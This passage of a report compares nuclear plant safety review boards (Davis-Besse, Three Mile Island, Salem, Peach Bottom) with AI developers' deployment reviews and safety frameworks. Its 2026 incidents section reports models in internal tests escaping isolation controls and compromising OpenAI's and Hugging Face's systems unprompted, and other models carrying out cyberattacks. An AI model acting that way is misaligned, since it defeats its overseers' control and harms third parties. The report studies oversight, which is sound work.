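The NRC demanded an explanation. In its *Response to Demand for Information* (2007), FENOC stood by its original investigations and said it had not been sensitive to the NRC's likely interest in the new reports. It also denied meaning to suggest that it could not have identified the leak before the 2000 outage even if it had cleaned the head. The dispute led to a further NRC order covering all three of the company's nuclear sites.

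At 4 inches a year, acid would take about 20 months to corrode through 6.63 inches of steel, and the reactor ran for about 22 months between the 2000 outage and the February 2002 shutdown. At that rate, most of the cavity could have formed after the last inspection, although FENOC's investigators thought the corrosion had probably gone on for several years.

If the corrosion was that fast, a proper inspection in April 2000 might have found a leaking nozzle and only a small amount of damage. The leak alone would still have been reason enough to act, since the licence did not allow the plant to run with a leaking nozzle. Staff could also have known that something was wrong without predicting the size of the hole. Between 1994 and 1998 the deposits on the head grew even though leakage from the flanges had stopped or was minor, and the colour of the deposits indicated corroding steel.

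Some people at the plant had learned that last lesson. In May 2001, an engineer from Davis-Besse gave a talk at an industry workshop on the lessons from 1998, when acid corroded the valve nuts. One lesson was that staff had failed to recognise red and brown deposits as a sign of major corrosion. The final slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" Red and brown deposits had covered parts of the plant's own reactor head a year before the workshop.

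### Design, information or priorities

Three of the failures came mainly from how the review bodies were designed. The company board did not visit when the reactor head was open to view. The corrective action review board saw only problems that others had already called serious. Neither committee had a clear duty to examine the long deferral of a modification or a letter defending continued operation. A project review group and a committee that set the scope of outage work controlled the deferrals, and the main reason for the delay was cost.

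The membership of the company board seems to have mattered less. Neither FENOC's presentation nor the task force's discussion of oversight criticises it. A metallurgist or corrosion specialist might have asked better questions about rust on a filter, but would have started from the same bad information if they had heard only the Magnaflux explanation.

Poor information explains the false audit finding and perhaps the board's weak response in 1999, but not the whole case, because good information did reach people with authority. A senior manager watched the videotape of the head at the start of the 2000 outage, approved the use of water for cleaning, and had no further involvement in the work. Other managers knew that deposits remained when the cleaning stopped. Workers had removed the equipment after the first day without consulting the engineer in charge, and they moved the head back to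 the reactor on schedule the same day.

Misplaced priorities were therefore the most important failure, and they made the others worse. Engineering cuts and a tight outage schedule left fewer people and little time to investigate. Once managers had accepted boric acid on the head as normal, reports of it seemed routine, so they did not reach senior reviewers.

Better committee rules could still have helped. If two members of the company board had watched the tapes at the plant in April 2000, their objection could have put the restart on hold until the chief executive replied in writing. The extra cleaning would have taken a few days, compared with the two years the reactor eventually stayed shut. The company might have overruled the two members to avoid that delay, but it would have had to do so knowingly.

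### What changed before the 2004 restart

FENOC replaced much of the plant's senior management and created a vice president for oversight. It promised to give safety more weight in its bonuses, treat repeated faults as significant, and review whether its audits were adequate. A director-level manager would chair the corrective action review board, which would also check lower-level reports. A new engineering assessment board would review the quality of technical work, as similar boards already did at the company's other two plants. The company also bought an unused reactor head from the cancelled Midland plant in Michigan.

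It also set up a restart overview panel, made up mostly of people with nuclear experience. Myers told the NRC that the members included Chris Bakken from the D.C. Cook plant; Lou Storz, who had been at Davis-Besse in the early 1990s; and Gere Witt, the local county administrator. Another member was Jack Martin, apparently the board member who had helped with the first investigation.

The panel was closer to the decision than the company board had been. It reported to three top executives, and Myers said the company would not ask the NRC for permission to restart until the panel was comfortable. That gave the panel something close to a veto, though it depended on an executive's promise. Witt was also an unusual member, since review boards rarely include anyone who answers to the plant's neighbours.

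Some of the improvements were slow to take effect. A team of eleven NRC inspectors and contractors examined the corrective action program over ten months in 2003 and early 2004. The NRC accepted that the program was adequate, but found that the plant's evaluations of problems were still inadequate and "based upon preconceived conclusions". Quality assurance had told managers much the same in 1999. FENOC responded with another improvement plan.

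The NRC approved the restart in March 2004. *EA-03-214*, the approval letter and accompanying order, required independent assessments of operations, engineering, corrective actions and safety culture every year for five years. The plant also had to shut down partway through its next operating cycle to inspect important parts of the reactor's cooling system.

The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations for changes at the agency itself, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The recommendations included better guidance for inspectors on unexplained leaks, deferred modifications and the effect of outage schedules on safety work.

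INPO warned other operators in a confidential report that putting production ahead of safety might be a wider problem. The public learned of the warning only because someone leaked the report to the *New York Times* in November 2002 (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

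## Other cases in which committees caught or missed problems

Davis-Besse was only one plant, and its review bodies may have been unusually weak. Three earlier cases offer a partial check: the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, two failed automatic shutdowns at Salem in 1983, and the 1987 shutdown of Peach Bottom. At Three Mile Island and Salem, many of the important facts never reached a reviewer who could use them. At Peach Bottom, the industry's own evaluators told the company's chairman what was wrong more than a year before the shutdown.

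Successes are harder to document, because nobody convenes a presidential commission on an accident that a committee prevented.

### Three Mile Island: equipment that nobody had to review

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 probably began in the condensate polishers, which purify water on its way back to the steam generators. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system then stuck open and let coolant escape. Neither the polishers nor the valve counted as "safety-related", so the NRC did not require the plant's owner to apply its quality assurance program to them.

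The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the quality assurance plan of the operator, Metropolitan Edison, met the NRC's requirements, but that those requirements were inadequate. They called for less review from outside line management than was normal in other safety-critical industries, and they didn't require anyone outside line management to assess whether the operating procedures were safe. An onsite committee, made up mostly of line managers, could not have provided that outside assessment.

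Metropolitan Edison had a corporate review committee, at least for Unit 1, but the commission judged that independent assessment of general plant operations was "minimal" and that the company had no effective system of checks and balances.

The polishers had given trouble for 18 months. In November 1978 a mechanic tripped a switch on their control panel that he mistook for a light switch, shutting down the entire plant and starting emergency systems. The company's only response was to put a guard on the switch. That prevented a repeat of the mistake but left open the more important question of why a fault in such minor equipment could shut down a reactor.

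A review committee would normally examine a shutdown of that kind as a reportable event, but it would have depended on the plant's written account. The President's Commission found "repeated omissions, inadequate failure analyses, and inadequate corrective actions" in Unit 2's event reports. A careful reader could have sent back a bad report, but not if it omitted the facts that would have raised suspicion.

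One failure was much closer to an onsite committee's core work. In 1978 the plant revised its procedure for testing the block valves in the emergency feedwater system, which supplies the steam generators if the main pumps stop. Nobody noticed that the revision violated the technical specifications, and the company broke its own rules in approving it. On the day of the accident these valves were closed when they should have been open, possibly because of a test two days earlier.

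One of the main reasons to have a committee read procedures is to catch conflicts like this one. Either the reviewers missed it or the staff bypassed them. A second review might have found the error. The company was supposed to review every procedure every two years, but it had no plan for doing so and had not reviewed any of Unit 2's procedures that were more than two years old.

The most useful warnings came from other plants. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at reactors built by Babcock and Wilcox, which also supplied Unit 2's reactor, but the company had not told its customers. A September 1977 incident at Davis-Besse resembled the accident at Unit 2 in several ways. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock and Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions. According to the President's Commission, acting on that warning could have prevented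 the accident.

A more independent committee at Three Mile Island would not have known about a memo inside another company, but it might have noticed how badly the plant handled the reports it did receive. Analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports, which sometimes took months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on experience elsewhere. The full-time engineering group that the NRC required after the accident was partly meant to handle such reports properly.

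Senior management had received one relevant warning and put off acting on it. In spring 1977 consultants from Booz, Allen and Hamilton recommended that the parent company clarify who was responsible for what, improve communication between its subsidiaries and set minimum standards for operating its nuclear plants safely. The parent had already recognised that one organisation should run the plants, but it didn't combine the responsibilities until after the accident, about two years later.

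The commission blamed Metropolitan Edison as well as the NRC's rules. The utility could have applied quality assurance to the relief valve without being told to. It had also failed to carry out parts of its existing plan, and it employed too few people to do the inspections the plan required.

### Salem: the first failure looked like a success

A reactor trip at Salem, in New Jersey, depends on two circuit breakers. Opening either one cuts power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core. On 25 February 1983, Unit 1's protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute.

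An NRC team arrived the next day. Its questions led the operator, Public Service Electric and Gas (PSE&G), to look again at a computer printout from another trip three days earlier, which showed that both breakers had failed then too. PSE&G had restarted the reactor on 23 February without realising this. In June, the NRC told Senator Joseph Biden that the plant had run for three days after the restart with a protection system that could not be considered operable.

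Both events happened at low power and posed no serious threat to the public. If they had happened at full power, the pressure in the reactor's cooling system could have risen considerably unless the operators acted promptly.

The first failure was easy to miss because the reactor did shut down. On 22 February the plant lost part of its electrical supply, and the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip about when the automatic signal arrived. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch, put it back and tripped the reactor. The timing of entries on the printout showed that the automatic system had failed, but the operations staff weren't well trained to read the printout.

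In *Salem Restart Evaluation*, Dircks (1983) sent the Commission the NRC staff's account of what had gone wrong. PSE&G reviewed each trip but had no formal procedure for doing so systematically. If the onsite committee had met before the restart on 23 February, it would have heard about a trip that had apparently worked. To find the problem, a member would have had to ask which signal had opened the breakers, and someone would have had to check.

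Reviewers could have started asking about the breakers earlier. Unit 2 had a breaker fail a test in August 1982 and had another breaker failure on 6 January 1983, during a real trip. Staff then had the trip devices on Unit 1's breakers cleaned, lubricated and readjusted. But they wrote the work orders as if the breakers were unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance department did not review the work. The breakers were missing from the list staff used to classify equipment, and nobody asked the engineering department, although the plant's procedure required it.

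PSE&G had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. Westinghouse, which made them, had published maintenance advice in 1974, but PSE&G didn't know about it.

After the failures, PSE&G checked about 15,670 work orders that staff had marked as unrelated to safety. By its count, only 35 were wrong under the rules in force at the time, although another 132 lacked the documents needed to tell. The error rate was low, about one in 450, but a mistake of the same kind had removed independent review from the equipment that shuts down the reactor. Such mistakes would also have been hard to find by sampling, because an auditor who picked 100 of those orders at random would have had about a one-in-five chance of finding any of the 35.

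Official risk estimates gave reviewers little reason to worry. The federal Reactor Safety Study had estimated that a reactor like Salem's would fail to trip about 3.6 times in 100,000 attempts. The NRC calculated that, at ten trips a year, this meant one failure in roughly 2,800 years of operation, but Salem had two failures in four days. The estimate may have been reasonable for well-maintained breakers, but Salem's had gone without maintenance for years.

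### What the NRC concluded about Salem's committees

Salem already had three review committees. The NRC staff identified two principal causes. It faulted the attitude to safety that corporate managers had shown when they gave direction and priorities to the committees and the operating staff, and it found that managers and supervisors had not insisted that people follow procedures. The NRC staff thought the company's organisation and written programs were basically sound, but that the company had not put enough effort into making them work.

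This is criticism of the executives more than the committees. It leaves open whether the committees had asked for more attention to maintenance and been turned down, or had accepted the executives' priorities without objecting. The remedy depends on which happened, since a committee that executives ignore needs a better route to the chief executive, while one that never objects needs different members.

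Dircks also reported that PSE&G had not been aggressive about finding and correcting its own faults but had responded to outside evaluations, including one by INPO in 1981. This suggests that outside reviewers can get a company to act when its own staff cannot. The evidence is modest because the NRC was one of the outsiders, and it thought the company's responses to INPO had achieved less than expected.

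Commissioner Victor Gilinsky did not share his colleagues' confidence that PSE&G had found and fixed the underlying causes. He complained that the papers supporting the restart had left out some of the most important violations, which appeared only when the Commission later took enforcement action. The NRC proposed a fine of $850,000.

PSE&G made three changes that affected review.

The first was a formal procedure for every trip. If the cause was clear and all the equipment had worked, the operations manager could authorise a restart, and the onsite committee would review the event later. If either was in doubt, the committee had to investigate before startup, and the plant's general manager could decide only after hearing its recommendation.

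This rule alone might not have helped on 22 February, because nobody at the plant had any doubt. The NRC staff saw the weakness and asked for an instrument specialist to read the printout after every trip, before the plant restarted. This was probably more useful than another committee meeting, since the specialist would know how quickly each piece of equipment should respond.

Since January, PSE&G had also been moving its quality assurance staff from the head office in Newark to the plant. The department had become isolated from the rest of the organisation, and its auditors tended to be generalists. Reviewers at Salem had been too far from the work to notice that maintenance staff were labelling it wrongly, and moving the reviewers closer would help them notice such errors.

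The third change was a new Nuclear Oversight Committee, set up for a one-year trial. It would have three to five members, including nuclear utility executives, professors and former regulators. PSE&G told the NRC that the committee would direct managers' attention to safety through "disciplined, intellectual curiosity". It would meet at least quarterly and report to the vice president in charge of nuclear operations.

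Adding a fourth committee was an odd way to fix poor direction of the first three, and the new committee reported to a vice president who was part of the management under criticism. But the professors and former regulators on it had no careers at the company to protect. The NRC also planned to read the committee's quarterly reports, so the vice president could not ignore them unnoticed.

### Peach Bottom: an accurate warning that changed little

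On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and throwing paper balls at each other. INPO had been warning the company about the plant's performance for more than two years.

The dates below come from TMI-Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*. TMI-Alert is a watchdog group that openly criticizes the plant's owner, but it quotes INPO's letters and reports at some length.

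| Date | Warning or event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds "clear evidence of declining performance" and calls the problems longstanding |
| December 1985 | INPO finds that performance is still declining and lists 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving the conduct of staff |
| January 1986 | INPO's president, Zack Pate, writes to the company's chairman that standards are "unacceptably low" |
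| June 1986 | An NRC report describes the operators as well qualified, with a positive attitude to safety. In the same month, the agency issues a $200,000 fine over the handling of control rods |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the shutdown |
| October 1987 | INPO finds little clear action on holding corporate managers accountable |
| January 1988 | Pate rejects the company's reorganisation plan because most of the key managers are the same |
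| February to April 1988 | The company's president resigns and its chairman retires |
| August 1988 | The NRC proposes a fine of $1.25 million |

INPO did much of what an offsite board should do in this case, although it is not a plant's own review board. It noticed a decline and told the most senior person in the company. Pate predicted in his letter that staff performance would not improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for change.

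INPO also seems to have noticed problems before the NRC did, at least among the control room operators. The NRC's favourable report on the operators came five months after Pate's letter. The NRC did know that the plant had problems. It complained of a "pattern of inattention to detail" when it issued the fine, and in July 1986 it told a congressional committee that Peach Bottom was among the ten most hazardous plants in the country.

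The company did too little in response to the warnings. INPO had identified out-of-date drawings and procedures as a problem in 1980, and fixing them required no difficult engineering. When INPO's evaluators checked 23 drawings in the radioactive waste control room in 1987, 22 were out of date, some by as many as 15 revisions.

INPO could not order the company to do anything. According to TMI-Alert, its criticism eventually led to the top executives losing their jobs, but by then the plant had been shut for most of a year and was losing the company millions of dollars a month. It is hard to say how much INPO would have achieved without the NRC's order.

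In June 1988 the general counsel to Pennsylvania's governor wrote in comments on the restart plan that the company's independent assessment organisations needed "even greater independence". The counsel also wanted proof that they had gone back over old problem reports that might have received inadequate responses. These comments suggest that the state had little faith in the company's internal checks, but they are too general to show what any particular committee had seen or recommended.

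### Three types of failure

The cases fall into three groups, depending on how far the information got.

| Type of failure | Examples | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers were not told | Three Mile Island: relief valves stuck open at other plants. Salem: the breakers failed on 22 February | Better reporting between companies, and specialists who check raw data |
| Managers were told but deferred action | Three Mile Island: the consultants' advice of 1977. Peach Bottom: the out-of-date drawings | A deadline, and a named executive who has to approve each extension |
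| Managers were warned and did too little | Peach Bottom: INPO's letters about falling standards | A reviewer who can reach the directors or the regulator |

Davis-Besse had failures of all three types.

Outside members help a committee most in the last two groups, because outsiders find it easier to repeat an unwelcome message. They help much less when the committee hasn't been told about the problem. If three professors had been on Salem's onsite committee, they would probably still have accepted that the reactor had tripped normally on 22 February, unless one of them had asked for the printout and known how to read it.

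Deferral is often hard to tell from refusal. A manager who postpones a repair usually agrees that it is a good idea, so the committee has no disagreement to report. After the third or fourth postponement, the effect is the same as a refusal. Committees could therefore treat repeated deferral as a rejection of their advice and report it to more senior managers.

In the first group, the cause was often a wrong label, as with the relief valve at Three Mile Island and the work orders at Salem, rather than a person hiding something. A committee that picks its own subjects could start with the equipment for which a wrong label would matter most.

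The third group looks simpler in hindsight than it was. INPO listed 431 shortfalls at Peach Bottom in one evaluation, and most would never have shut the plant down. An executive who receives hundreds of criticisms has to decide which are urgent. The number of criticisms is a weak excuse at Peach Bottom because Pate's letter identified the main problem. It is still a good reason for a board to give an executive three serious concerns instead of forty of mixed importance.

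### The missing successes

The clearest catch in these cases came from outside the company. The NRC team at Salem asked about the earlier trip, and within a day PSE&G had found the first breaker failure in data it already had. Management acted because the NRC would not let the plant restart until the company had replaced the faulty parts and rewritten its procedures. INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom were also correct, but management there did too little about them before the shutdown.

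The plant's own committee did not catch the problem in either case. There are very few well-documented examples of an onsite committee refusing an unsafe restart, or of an offsite board spotting a decline before INPO and the NRC did.

That is weak evidence that they don't happen. When an onsite committee sends back a bad test procedure, the result is a line in the minutes and a better procedure two weeks later. The engineer who wrote it doesn't want to publicise the mistake, and nobody can prove that the original version would have damaged anything. An offsite board's most valuable work may be a private conversation that leads a chief nuclear officer to replace a plant manager, which the company will probably announce as a move to another post.

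We cannot work out how often committees succeed from the public failures alone. Suppose plant committees had the chance to catch 100 serious problems and caught 97. The public would hear about three failures. It would also hear about three if there had been only six problems and the committees had caught three, but the success rate would be 50 percent instead of 97 percent.

Palisades in Michigan is a current case in which it is hard to tell whether a committee caught or missed a problem. *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (Combs, October 2026) reported that work to restart the plant was going ahead and that the NRC would let Holtec retrieve a tipped fuel assembly. Holtec's offsite board also looks at the plant's safety culture. The board succeeded if it told Holtec about problems in the work environment before the NRC made its findings,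 though only to a limited extent if Holtec did not act, and it failed if it visited and noticed nothing. The minutes that would show which happened are probably unpublished.

### How one could test whether boards work

No published study appears to compare the safety records of plants with stronger and weaker review boards, and such a study would be difficult to do well.

Good managers may both run a safe plant and appoint a demanding board, which would make the plant's record look like the board's achievement even if the board had contributed nothing. Boards can also come after failures, as PSE&G's oversight committee and FENOC's restart panel at Davis-Besse did. Someone making a simple comparison would find impressive boards at troubled plants and might conclude that boards cause trouble.

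Serious failures are also rare, so chance has a large effect. Suppose plants with weak boards have a serious lapse once every 50 years of operation and plants with strong boards once every 100. If researchers followed 50 reactors of each kind for ten years, they would expect about ten lapses in the first group and five in the second. But even if boards had no effect, the first group would have ten or more of the 15 lapses about 15 percent of the time.

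The researchers would also need to measure how strong a board is, and the written rules are a poor guide to that. A company can have outside members who never disagree with anyone, or a board of its own employees who are stubborn and well informed.

A better approach would start with problems that the NRC later found and look back through the minutes to see whether the onsite committee or the offsite board raised each problem first, how long before the NRC did, and what management did about it. The NRC is well placed to do this because its inspectors can already ask for the minutes. It could publish totals without naming plants, which would make companies less nervous about what their committees write down.

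The study would also have to count warnings that came to nothing. Otherwise a board that complained about everything would get a perfect score, even though its executives couldn't have known which complaint to act on. The minutes would also miss any problem that a committee fixed so early that the NRC never had a reason to look for it. Researchers could find some of these by sampling rejected proposals and asking independent engineers what would probably have happened if the plant had gone ahead.

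## How AI developers now review deployment decisions

The companies that build the most powerful AI models also have internal bodies that judge whether a model is safe to use. The oldest rules for these bodies date from September 2023. Each company wrote its own rules. The companies have no shared standard like ANSI N18.7, and no operating licence to which the rules could be attached.

An AI company publishes a safety framework that explains how it tests powerful models and decides whether to train, use or release them. Deployment often has two steps. Staff first use a new model inside the company, sometimes for months, and the company may then release it to the public. Internal deployment can be risky on its own, because the model may write the company's software and help build the next model.

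### The rules at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) describes the company's own approach to severe risks. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic follows version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026.

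| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Staff experts write a risk report and colleagues criticise it | Internal governance bodies |
| Who is from outside? | Experts the group may consult, and directors on the board's safety committee | Usually some trusted readers, and formal external reviewers in certain cases | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
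| What triggers review? | A planned deployment, or signs that a model has reached a risk threshold | A report every three to six months, a much more capable release, or a much riskier internal model | A model reaching a critical capability level |
| Is internal use covered? | In some cases | Yes, for models that pose significantly greater risks | Large-scale internal use, for some capabilities |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, and sometimes the board and the trust as well | A governance body approves the safety case |
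| Who hears of a disagreement? | The board's safety committee can ask for reports, but gets no automatic notice | The board and the trust receive the internal criticism with each decision | Unclear |
| What is published? | Both frameworks and reports on individual models | The policy, redacted risk reports and any full external review | The framework and reports on individual models |

### OpenAI: an advisory group and a board committee

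OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks more like a nuclear plant's onsite committee than its offsite board. Its members are leaders from different parts of the company, and they recommend which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive can accept or reject their advice.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI requires them during development too, even if it has no plans to release the model. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a threshold if tests cannot rule that out. This guards against wrongly concluding that a model is below the threshold, an error similar to a wrong "no" in 50.59 screening, which can let a plant change skip full evaluation.

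OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above management. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024 and gave it authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. US nuclear review boards have usually lacked such a formal power. But the directors have to know about a problem before they can delay a release, and they depend largely on management to tell them.

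The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee these risks. They carry legal responsibility, but a subsidiary's board seems very unlikely to stop a launch that the parent company's chief executive wants.

The advisory group also needs people to do the testing. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI only reassigned staff, the group's advice would be worse if fewer people worked full time on the evidence.

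### Anthropic: two executives decide, then the board hears

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and what to deploy. The officer is an employee in charge of carrying out the company's responsible scaling policy. The two then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

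Sending the criticism to the directors along with the decision is a good rule. It lets them read what worried the staff even if no one formally disagreed, which a nuclear plant's 24-hour notice requires. However, the directors usually see the criticism only after the executives have decided.

The two executives cannot approve the report alone if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that models like Anthropic's pose a high risk, but the new one adds little because rivals already offer similar models. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, treats this requirement as a special additional commitment. The requirement makes sense because a company under commercial pressure can easily believe that argument.

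Anthropic's responsible scaling officer approves deployments, interprets the policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it. These jobs can conflict, so staff can also report to an executive who does not work for the officer, and can take a complaint about the officer to a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all complaints, including unfounded ones.

Anthropic bars outside reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Constellation's rules for its offsite board contain nothing comparable. But Anthropic requires a full external review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the report's public version leaves out important information, though the trust can also request one.

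The external reviewers get 30 days to comment, starting within a week of the report reaching the board, so their review may arrive a month after the executives have acted. Anthropic says it will try to finish future external reviews before the board's review.

In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. Critics were then accusing the company of racing towards AI that can build itself, so that part may be the threshold for automated research. If so, one of the two conditions for a compulsory external review has been met.

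When the company determines that an internal model is significantly riskier, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Staff could be using the model throughout that month. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on review before internal deployment, so there is also an earlier, private check. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is not an independent reviewer.

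Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The July version was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a record of them. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but staff and outsiders have to keep checking which promises still apply.

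The February version made a much bigger change than most. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

### Google DeepMind: approval by internal councils

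Google's reviewers have a stronger formal role than OpenAI's advisory group. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks company terms, Google cannot broadly deploy a model until an internal governance body approves a documented safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

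The February 2025 version of the framework named three such bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. In September 2025 the company extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Requiring a committee's approval is more useful than asking its advice only if the members are willing to refuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique in a newsletter about AI risk, describes the new governance section as thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. Google DeepMind promises to involve outside parties where this is "required or appropriate", which leaves most of the choice to the company.

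### The 2026 incidents

The most revealing incident at OpenAI happened during internal cybersecurity tests, before any release. OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards to see what they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

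OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. As with the mislabelled work orders at Salem, an early misjudgement had removed a check. A committee that met only before public releases would have had no reason to review the test.

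It is less clear who reviewed the incident afterwards. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, response teams investigate the cause, scope and effects of a safety incident, and the company may hold a retrospective "if needed". The framework's section on incidents gives the Safety Advisory Group no role. A nuclear plant's onsite committee, by contrast, normally reviews every reportable event.

In response, OpenAI now requires a monitoring system that samples everything its most capable models produce during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release.

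Anthropic disclosed in June that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. In its August risk report, it cited similar incidents when it raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed in the report that staff were heavily using a model more capable than any it had released (SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026)).

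The same report exposed an 11-month failure in Anthropic's own safeguards, during which the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for conversations with contractors. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of these exchanges at 133 million, or roughly 400,000 a day. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had published in February, which suggests that the people who reached it had incomplete information.

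The company deserves some credit for publishing this. Its policy helped, because it requires each risk report to cover cases in which safeguards differed from what the previous report described. But someone could have found the gap in an afternoon by testing the filter on one contractor account, much as the auditors at Davis-Besse could have watched the videotapes.

### Reviews that delayed or changed a release

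OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest case of a delay. In August 2026 the company paused work on Astra after concluding that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It also stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards.

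On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had confirmed Astra's Critical rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical, and the company required stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI has since released it.

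In this case, a threshold written in advance affected a valuable product, and most published frameworks have no comparable example. The evidence that the review bodies made a difference is weaker, because the accounts credit the decision to OpenAI as a whole. The Safety Advisory Group may have pressed for the pause or merely agreed to it. The Hugging Face breach had also just embarrassed management and given it a reason to be careful. OpenAI concluded that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

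In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its previous models, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections included filters of the kind that Anthropic later left off for contractors, so the cautious decision at launch did not ensure that the safeguard was on everywhere afterwards.

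OpenAI now wants some of the review to happen earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A review at this stage could catch a dangerous test, whereas one just before release could not. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

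### What the law requires

The law mostly requires a large developer to publish safety rules and follow them, which is not the same as requiring it to have a review body, let alone an independent one.

| Law or code | Duty to publish and follow rules | Duty to have a review body |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, for large developers | No particular body, but the framework must describe internal governance |
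| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, on similar lines | No particular body |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks | None |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Signatories must write a framework, follow it and publish a summary if necessary | Signatories must assign responsibility for oversight and assurance, which a board committee can provide |

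SB 53 comes closest to dealing with deployment decisions. It requires large developers to explain how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

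A developer that promises an advisory group in its SB 53 framework has to keep that promise, just as a nuclear licensee has to follow its quality assurance program. However, no agency has to accept the developer's promise first, and the developer can later weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The NRC, by contrast, controls reductions in a licensee's commitments.

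New York will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for federal law, both states require developers to publish a framework and report on individual models. Anthropic wants federal law to also require regular risk reports on a company's overall position and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

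The EU code requires the most internal structure. Its signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring serious risks, and for checking that the whole process works. A company can instead show in another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

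Written compliance may still do little to reduce risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a template framework based mainly on the EU code, with blanks for a company to fill in. METR warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could use it to produce a respectable document in a few days, even if nobody there had refused a launch.

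### Outside evaluators and the argument over making them compulsory

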